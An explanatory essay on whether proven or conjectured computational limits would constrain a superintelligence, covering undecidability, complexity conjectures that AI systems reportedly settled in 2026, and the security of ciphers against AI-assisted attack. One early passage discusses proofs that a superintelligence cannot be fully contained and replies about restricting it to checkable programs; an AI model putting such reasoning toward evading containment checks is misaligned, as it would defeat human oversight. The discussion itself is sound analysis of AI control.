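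In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide, for every program, whether its results have a particular property, such as sometimes including the answer 7, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page, which anyone can check.

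In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to AI safety. Their proof takes any program and builds a new one that runs the original in isolation, then harms people if and only if the original stops. A checker that could decide whether any given program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could guarantee the total containment of a superintelligence, because it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

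The proof is sound, and it applies to superintelligent checkers as well as human ones, but only if the checker must give a verdict on every program. A real checker can answer "I can't tell", and its owners can refuse to run anything it doesn't clear. Similarly, a bridge inspector doesn't need a method for assessing every possible steel structure, because the council can refuse to open a bridge whose design he can't assess.

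Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) made this reply formally in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But a designer can start with a few operations that provably meet the standard and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which still allows infinitely many systems. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps, which programmers can guarantee, for example, by fixing in advance how many times each loop repeats.

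This refutes the claim that undecidability makes a safe superintelligence impossible. But it doesn't show that anyone could build a superintelligence from such operations, or define "harms nobody" mathematically. Developers train today's large models rather than assembling them from parts with proven properties. A guarantee that a system will stop also does little to make it safe, since a system that runs for one second can send a harmful message in that second.

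Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. You can run the program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will repeat forever. But a kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8,192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2,466</sup>, and nobody could wait for a program to go through them all. In practice, the question is usually how long a calculation takes.

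### Enormous circuits and enormous chessboards

Succinct Circuit Value, which Nielsen offered in 1998 as a problem no superintelligence could solve efficiently, shows how a proved limit on time works. The input is a short rule that takes the number of any gate in a circuit and gives its type and the gates that feed it. If gate numbers are 100 binary digits long, the rule can describe 2<sup>100</sup> gates, which is far too many to work through one by one.

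No shortcut works for every large circuit that a short rule describes. Any calculation that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps can be written as such a circuit, so a fast method for all of them would speed up all those calculations, and the time hierarchy theorem rules that out. Many individual circuits are still easy to evaluate. For example, a chain of 2<sup>100</sup> gates that each turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 returns its input unchanged. No simulation is needed to see this, because the number of flips is even.

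Chess is provably hard in the same way. For boards of any size, no method can quickly decide in every position which side will win. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that problems that stay hard for computers would always leave work for people. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in just this way, and computers beat people at both. A chess program only has to play better than its opponent on a board of 64 squares, which doesn't require solving every position on every board.

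### Naam's argument that AI will be weak

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, used computational hardness to argue against the scenario in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. His main example was simulating molecules. This is still difficult, although a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times as long when the molecule is twice as big.

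Gwern supplied the missing steps for a broader argument that AI will have only small effects. The argument uses the term "NP-hard", which describes problems at least as hard as every problem in NP.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves tasks only slightly larger than its rivals can.
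4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even an AI that is the best agent in the world will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together will too.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the first five premises are all doubtful or false. Proofs that a problem is hard usually apply to methods that must find the exact best answer in every possible case, and agents can relax nearly all of those conditions. Specialists have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the task, as when a warehouse owner paints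 lines on the floor to guide robots that see badly.

On the third premise, Gwern points out that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a calculation thousands of times faster, and a successful agent can acquire more hardware. How much this helps depends on the task. If a task with n items takes n<sup>2</sup> steps, 10,000 times as much computing lets you handle 100 times as many items. If it takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the same increase lets you handle only 13 more, and closing the whole 670,000-fold gap between the brain and Landauer's limit would let you handle 19 more. Naam's side is therefore right about exact answers to exponentially hard problems, though few practical tasks require them.

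The fourth premise fails wherever small advantages compound. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any one fails. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the plan 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. The premise holds in other settings, such as delivery routing, where a route that is one per cent shorter saves about one per cent of the fuel. Gwern adds that owners can copy an AI, so many small effects could add up to a large one.

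Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to human brains as much as to computers. He wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Naam supported his case with a calculation. If designing a mind is an N<sup>2</sup> problem, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it does twice the team's work in the same time. It can therefore design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. But this assumes that the team could design only a mind as intelligent as itself, when it had just built one twice as intelligent.

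A later post by Naam starts from the more consistent assumption that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as N<sup>2</sup>, intelligence rises to 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 in the following generations and never exceeds 4. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty greater than linear prevents a runaway, but he acknowledged that these figures leave out general improvements in hardware. If computing power also doubles between generations, the same formula gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no upper limit. If difficulty grows exponentially, the same doubling eventually adds only about 0.7 of a unit each time.

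So the forecast depends on how quickly the difficulty of designing minds grows and how much hardware the designers can get. No theorem establishes either one. Naam's N<sup>2</sup> comes from an analogy with chemistry, so the deciding premise is an engineering estimate.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagined an engineer who could collect perfect examples of how people behave in any situation and could use any learning method. The engineer had to find a program of limited length that behaved as a person might, at least slightly more often than chance. They argued that a fast method for doing this could also be used to quickly solve a problem that researchers believe is intractable. They concluded that nobody can create human-like intelligence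 by learning from data in any practical amount of time, and that AI systems built this way in the near future are "decoys".

The conclusion relies on the unproved assumption that randomized algorithms cannot quickly solve every problem in NP. Most researchers accept this assumption, so it is probably not the argument's weakest premise.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a weak point in a proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable. The proof requires that the examples can follow any pattern, and the hard patterns are ones that a mathematician can construct for the purpose. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. Learning to predict the output of a good cipher from examples is presumably hopeless, but it doesn't follow that learning French is too. Guerzhoy thinks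 a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that some patterns are much easier than others for any given learning system to learn.

His objection seems decisive against the current proof. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which suggests that at least this part of human behaviour has patterns a machine can learn. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity doesn't refute it. But even a repaired theorem would rule out only learning to behave like a human, and a superintelligence might not behave like one, just as the best chess programs don't play like people.

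### How conjectured limits fared in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, many of them about the limits of computing. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it had tried. More results followed from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by December AI had settled several of the best-known conjectures that people might have used to predict what a superintelligence could not do.

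| Conjecture or common belief | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) | False |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps | False |
| The Fourier transform of n samples takes at least about n log n steps | False. In the standard linear model, the figure is close to n√(log n) |
| Some method multiplies n × n matrices in about n<sup>2</sup> steps | False. The exponent is 9/4 |
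| Many problems are NP-hard even to approximate beyond a known point (the main consequence of the Unique Games Conjecture) | Proved |
| No short formula-like calculation gives the permanent of a matrix (VP ≠ VNP) | Proved |
| P and NP differ | Open |

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause mentions up to three of the variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

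A formula with n true-or-false variables has 2<sup>n</sup> settings to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs about 1.618<sup>n</sup> steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. For 100 variables, the exponential factor falls from 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed number c above zero for which every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the hardest formulas.

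OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October, and Anthropic published another the next day. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Within a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page elementary proof. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that they used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves.

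The algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic take 2 to the power of about n log log n / √(log n) steps, with an unstated constant multiplying the exponent. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, the fraction is 1.05 for a thousand variables, so the formula offers no gain over trying every possibility. For 2<sup>100</sup> variables it is still 0.66.

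Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of a formula with as many clauses as variables, this crossover point was about 2<sup>33,858</sup> clauses. Working with Claude models, Majdoddin improved the algorithm and lowered the crossover within days to about 2<sup>420</sup>, or 10<sup>126</sup>, which still exceeds the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover fell from 2<sup>2.2 trillion</sup> variables to 2<sup>8.6 billion</sup>. Majdoddin also proved, using a simplified measure of running time, that no algorithm of the same family can beat the earlier ones below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables.

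OpenAI's version is no more practical. Szeider showed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its main algorithm tries every setting of the variables when the formula has fewer than 2<sup>10 billion</sup> of them. Programmers solve real formulas with a method that records the cause of each dead end and avoids repeating it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that the new algorithms will never beat this method.

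Computer scientists call a method a "galactic algorithm" if it beats the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, blames them on the field's habit of treating polynomial time as efficient. A method that takes n<sup>1000</sup> steps runs in polynomial time, but it would take about 10<sup>301</sup> steps even when n is 2.

The new algorithms also don't speed up many other problems in NP. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the best methods for the shortest-route problem still take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A simple translation uses one variable for each pairing of an address with a position on the route. A hundred addresses then become 10,000 variables, and slightly reducing an exponent of 10,000 still leaves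 it far above the existing methods' exponent of about 100.

Hundreds of published results had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and most need only small repairs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies, for example, that no method can solve every formula of length L in 2 to the power L<sup>0.99</sup> steps. For a formula of length one million, L<sup>0.99</sup> is about 871,000, so a result that used to guarantee an exponent near a million now guarantees one about an eighth smaller. The paper also discusses still weaker conjectures to use if this one fails.

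### Multiplication, signals and matrices

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the fastest possible method would take about n log n steps, and mathematicians found a method that fast in 2019. Computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had also taken about n log n steps since the 1960s. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's October results reduced the number of steps for both problems by replacing log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a billion samples, that saves about one step in three trillion, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

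A bigger change came on 24 November. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI had proved that the Fourier transform needs only about n√(log n) steps and that the number can't be substantially lower. For a billion samples, √(log n) is about 5.5, compared with 30 for log n, although constant factors omitted from these formulas could cancel the advantage. The lower limit covers circuits whose gates only add and rescale numbers, so it doesn't rule out a faster method that uses other operations.

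On the same day OpenAI settled a question about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and researchers spent decades lowering the exponent. OpenAI's October results lowered it from 2.37117, where it stood in August 2026, to 2.25. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 3 means a trillion steps, 2.25 means a billion and 2 would have meant 100 million. OpenAI's November proof shows that no circuit built from ordinary arithmetic can sustain an exponent below 2.25 as the matrices grow.

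Here experts expected too much of future algorithms, whereas with the Exponential Time Hypothesis they expected too little. Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, had thought 2.37117 "too ugly" to be the final number. He was prepared to believe in 2.25 if nobody improved on it for 35 days. But he admitted in the blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

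### Hardness that AI confirmed

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns approximation, which Gwern lists among the ways around a hard problem. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible sit apart. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implied that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard too. Aaronson recalls that many researchers doubted the conjecture. OpenAI's October results proved it, so if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee 88 per cent for every guest list. This limit does not rule out a superintelligence doing much better on most lists.

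On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s as a simpler relative of P ≠ NP. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> terms, and the permanent is still the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The minus signs make many terms cancel in ways that allow a shortcut, so a 20 × 20 determinant takes only a few thousand multiplications. The best known method for the permanent of an n × n matrix takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

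Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's exact result. A circuit that computes the permanent of an n × n matrix by addition and multiplication needs at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)<sup>4/3</sup> gates, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the constant were 1, a matrix with a million rows would need at least 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> gates. The best known method would need about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. The theorem therefore leaves enormous room for a superintelligence to find a better method.

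Nearly all these limits concern the hardest inputs. One that covers most inputs is a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 and AI proved in November. It rules out one possible kind of quantum speed-up, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Given a vast supply of random bits and a yes-or-no question about them, a quantum computer cannot be enormously faster than an ordinary one. Most specialists had not expected that kind of speed-up to exist.

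### P versus NP

The biggest conjecture was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In a post a month earlier, he had written that a solution would require new techniques that AI would not find unaided. He also admitted there that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and that he had since given up predicting what it would prove next.

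Aaronson expects a solution sooner. After the November results, he wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had never expected a lower limit on matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, so seeing the first proved made him think the second was closer. But the results on matrices and permanents apply only to circuits that do arithmetic. A proof that P ≠ NP must also cover programs that manipulate individual bits in arbitrary ways.

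Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ has changed much less than his view of the timing. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts that confidence at 97 per cent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, 95 per cent afterwards and 96 per cent once AI had proved VP ≠ VNP. The small changes make sense because a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would be far faster than the methods that refuted the hypothesis, and nobody has found any sign of one.

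### Betting on an unproved limit

Theorems support the predictions that no superintelligence will find a general method for the halting problem or multiply matrices by ordinary arithmetic with an exponent below 2. A system might still avoid the first limit by handling only programs that are easy to check.

In early October 2026, it would have seemed almost as safe to predict that no superintelligence would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Able people had failed to refute the hypothesis for 27 years, and hundreds of papers depended on it. Within weeks, it was refuted by AI systems that were not yet superintelligent by the definition used here. A prediction that relies on a hardness conjecture therefore assumes that better mathematicians than those who have tried so far will also fail to refute it.

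The bet isn't hopeless, since AI proved several conjectured limits in the same two months. Calculating odds from these cases would be a mistake, because the problems AI has settled so far may differ from the ones it hasn't. P ≠ NP has much more support than the Exponential Time Hypothesis ever had. That hypothesis was a much stronger claim, which implied P ≠ NP, so it had more ways to be wrong.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not support the predictions people want to base on it, because it would show how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not how many steps any particular size requires. Suppose a method solved 3-SAT in 2<sup>n/1,000,000</sup> steps. That is exponential, so it would be compatible with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, yet it would solve a formula with ten million variables in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, steps. Nobody knows of such a method, and it probably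 doesn't exist. To rule it out, someone would have to prove that formulas of that size require at least some specific number of steps, like the twenty questions in the guessing game. For problems such as 3-SAT, that is even harder than proving how the difficulty grows.

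## Predictions that rest on encryption

Almost everyone who sends an encrypted message relies on an unproved limit of this kind. Some people say that even a superintelligence could not read such a message. They might mean that nobody can work out the message from the scrambled text, which is a claim about the cipher, the method of scrambling. They might also mean that nobody will ever learn the contents by any means, which is a claim about a whole system of people, devices and keys.

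The claim also needs a date. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. If a patient sends a medical record in 2026 and wants it kept private for 50 years, the cipher must withstand attacks until 2076.

### A cipher that gives nothing away

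In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a cipher called the one-time pad is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

Suppose someone wants to send a friend the message FRI, the day they will meet. The two already share a secret key of three random letters, LDU, and they number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to 0 after 25. F (5) plus L (11) makes Q (16), and R (17) plus D (3) makes U (20). I (8) plus U (20) makes 28, which wraps round to C (2). The sender transmits QUC, and the friend subtracts LDU to get FRI.

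An eavesdropper who intercepts QUC can try all 26<sup>3</sup> = 17,576 keys. The key LDU turns QUC into FRI, EGP turns it into MON, and each other day has exactly one key that produces it. All the keys were equally likely, so QUC is no more likely to come from FRI than from MON. If the eavesdropper thought Friday twice as likely as Monday before she intercepted the message, she should still think so afterwards. Her search gives her a list of every possible three-letter string, which she could have written without intercepting anything.

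A superintelligence could not work out the day either, because the ciphertext QUC contains no information about it. The proof does not rely on a model of the eavesdropper's mind, so it holds even if we cannot model a mind far smarter than ours.

The theorem holds only if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never used again. Shannon also proved that no cipher can be perfectly secret with fewer keys than possible messages. If the friends chose from only 1,000 keys, QUC could stand for at most 1,000 of the 17,576 strings, and the eavesdropper could rule out the rest.

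Long keys are awkward to deliver. A one-terabyte drive of random data would cover about four years of continuous telephone speech, but someone would first have to carry a copy to the other person. An online shop can't deliver a drive to every customer. A program that stretches a short key into a long one doesn't solve the problem, because the eavesdropper then only has to find the short key.

### Secrecy that depends on a hard problem

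Most practical encryption uses keys much shorter than the messages. Usually only one key will decrypt a long message into sensible text, so an eavesdropper has enough information to find the message and is stopped only by the amount of computation required.

If anyone can quickly test a proposed key to a cipher, finding the right key is a problem in NP. A proof that no fast method breaks such a cipher would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. The secrecy of every such cipher therefore still rests on the conjecture that no fast method breaks it.

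RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 47 by 59 to get 2,773 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 2,773 takes some searching. A typical RSA key contains the product of two primes that are each about 300 digits long. The owner publishes the product so that anyone can encrypt a message to her, and keeps the primes secret because they allow her to decrypt it. The conjecture that factoring is hard applies only to ordinary computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, though nobody has yet built one large enough.

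Lattice schemes are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the sender starts from a grid point and adds a small random error. The owner of the private key can find the original point, but for everyone else the search seems too long to be practical. NIST, the American standards agency, has adopted two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys shorter but may help attackers.

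Designers often publish a security proof, which shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some other problem. The scheme's security then rests on the conjecture that the other problem is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) discusses a 2012 paper on structured lattices that promised "very strong hardness guarantees". Its proof assumed that certain problems on "ideal lattices" were hard. The blog argues that later attacks have weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now advocate relying on them. If that is right, the proof is still valid but gives much less reassurance.

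### The energy needed to try every key

The simplest attack on a cipher such as AES, which most of the internet uses once both sides share a key, is to try every key. By Landauer's principle, an ordinary computer at 300 K needs at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules to erase one bit. If it erases just one bit for each key it counts, the attack takes at least that much energy multiplied by the number of keys tried.

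| Key length | Number of keys | Least energy to count them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.05 J | Lifting a small apple five centimetres |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> J | About one per cent of the world's electricity for a year |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> J | The Sun's output for about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

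Testing a key takes more work than counting it. If each test erased 10,000 bits, trying every 128-bit key would use about 90 years of the world's electricity. But the Sun gives off that much energy in 26 millionths of a second, so physics alone does not protect a 128-bit key from a system that controls a star. Physics protects a 256-bit key much better, because even counting through all the possible keys would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of nearly two billion Suns into energy.

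These figures assume that the computer erases information as it counts, which a reversible computer could avoid. They also leave out quantum search. A method that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 256-bit key would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do much better by testing keys alone. That limit also applies to every agent, but it doesn't cover attacks that exploit the cipher's design.

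Any prediction about a practical cipher depends above all on the assumption that nobody will find a good enough shortcut. This is the least secure assumption, because no law of physics guarantees it. In September 2026 Stephen Weis found the two primes behind RSA-896, a number that RSA's promoters had set as a public challenge. Each prime has 135 digits, and there are about 10<sup>132</sup> primes of the same length in bits. Counting through them at Landauer's limit would take about 3 × 10<sup>111</sup> joules, vastly more than all the matter in the observable universe could supply. Weis needed only ten days, because factoring methods don't try the primes one by one.

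### Factoring records and a withdrawn signature scheme

RSA-896 was the second factoring record that month, after the 862-bit number RSA-260, whose factors Eric Lu announced on 3 September (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor RSA-896 and describes the result in *RSA-896*. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the calculation took about 30 chip-years, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running for the whole ten days.

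These records came from faster engineering, so they are only weak evidence against the conjecture that factoring is hard. Most RSA keys now have 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks, estimates that such a key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. By that estimate, factoring one would take a trillion chip-years, or a thousand years on a billion chips. Some old 1,024-bit keys are in more danger. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found two ways to make these keys easier to attack.

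The attack on HAWK did use new mathematics. HAWK is a signature scheme, which shows who sent a message but does not hide its contents, and it too depends on a conjecture about lattices. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, found a better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

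The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Recovering a key for the smallest version was expected to take 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the size of their keys, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement on 28 July, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum, though they had known about the attack since June. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

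Two AI-assisted attacks in one summer suggest that two years of human review was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. Similar surprises have happened without AI, as when researchers broke SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, in an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic's researchers also used Claude Mythos Preview to study a weakened form of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The model made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack doesn't work on full AES, and even against the weakened form it is useless in practice, since the victim would have to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> texts of the attacker's choice. In early runs the model had found nothing and concluded that such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left. If human experts reason the same way, a long record without successful attacks may partly reflect how few people tried anything new.

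### Lattices under attack

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. One describes a quantum attack on some structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice schemes. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who assess reports of this kind.

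CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of compromising NIST's standards. The attack would take more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, far more than the best earlier attacks require.

The attack is important because its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. If n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes about n<sup>log n</sup> steps, with a constant left out of the exponent. NIST's schemes use blocks of size 256, so the formula would give only 2<sup>64</sup> steps if the constant were 1. The constant therefore determines whether the attack is a serious threat or too slow to carry out. NIST's schemes also become stronger by adding blocks of the same size,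 while the new speed-up applies only when the blocks themselves grow.

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum schemes, since a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort. NIST (2026) also assessed Anthropic's results and said it remained confident in its standards.

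Hardness conjectures can fail together. CIRG mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to give ordinary computers a slight speedup against structured lattices. The possibility of joint failure matters for CIRG's advice to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. If each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But a mathematician who can break one may also be able to break the other, so the chance is probably higher when the attacker is a superintelligence.

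Failed attempts by AI to break a cipher can also increase confidence in it. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts the results on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. How much an unsuccessful search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to find a weakness if one existed.

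Suppose you think a scheme has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious weakness, and that the model had an even chance of finding the weakness if it exists. If the model finds nothing, your estimate should fall to about 5 per cent, or only to about 9 per cent if the model had a one in ten chance of finding it. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried and how much effort they put in, which would help outsiders estimate the model's chance of finding a weakness. A prediction about a superintelligence depends mainly on the chance that a weakness exists at all, because such a system would be much more likely to find it.

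People sometimes announce attacks that don't work. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work helped inspire Shor's factoring method, posted *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. If correct, it would have undermined lattice cryptography in general. According to the security company Keyfactor, three other researchers proved about two weeks later that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution.

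### Discoveries that remain secret

The most serious results of 2026 may be unpublished. On 2 December the NSA and two other American government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly.

In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods and have moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

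Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or explained how badly the discoveries weaken them (CyberScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about the discoveries. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which serve much the same purposes as RSA with shorter keys. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a scheme broken if any attack beats its claimed strength, even if the attack is impractical.

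Outsiders can't tell from this whether the affected conjectures are false or just a little weaker than people thought. The companies' hurry is some evidence of a real problem, since a rushed migration is expensive and can disrupt important services. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that in October NIST still planned to wait until after 2030 to discourage RSA and elliptic curves. Soghoian notes that NIST now intends to bring that timetable forward.

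Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. The public record of attacks on a cipher leaves out any that governments keep secret. In 1974, for example, IBM designers knew of a powerful way to analyse ciphers but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics published it only around 1990. A cipher that has survived decades of published research may therefore have fared worse against secret research.

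### A sound cipher in a weak system

Even a perfect cipher protects a message only while it is encrypted. The sender has to write the message, the recipient has to read it, and both have to keep the key somewhere. These activities are outside the cipher's security model, so a superintelligence could look for a weakness in them without breaking the cipher.

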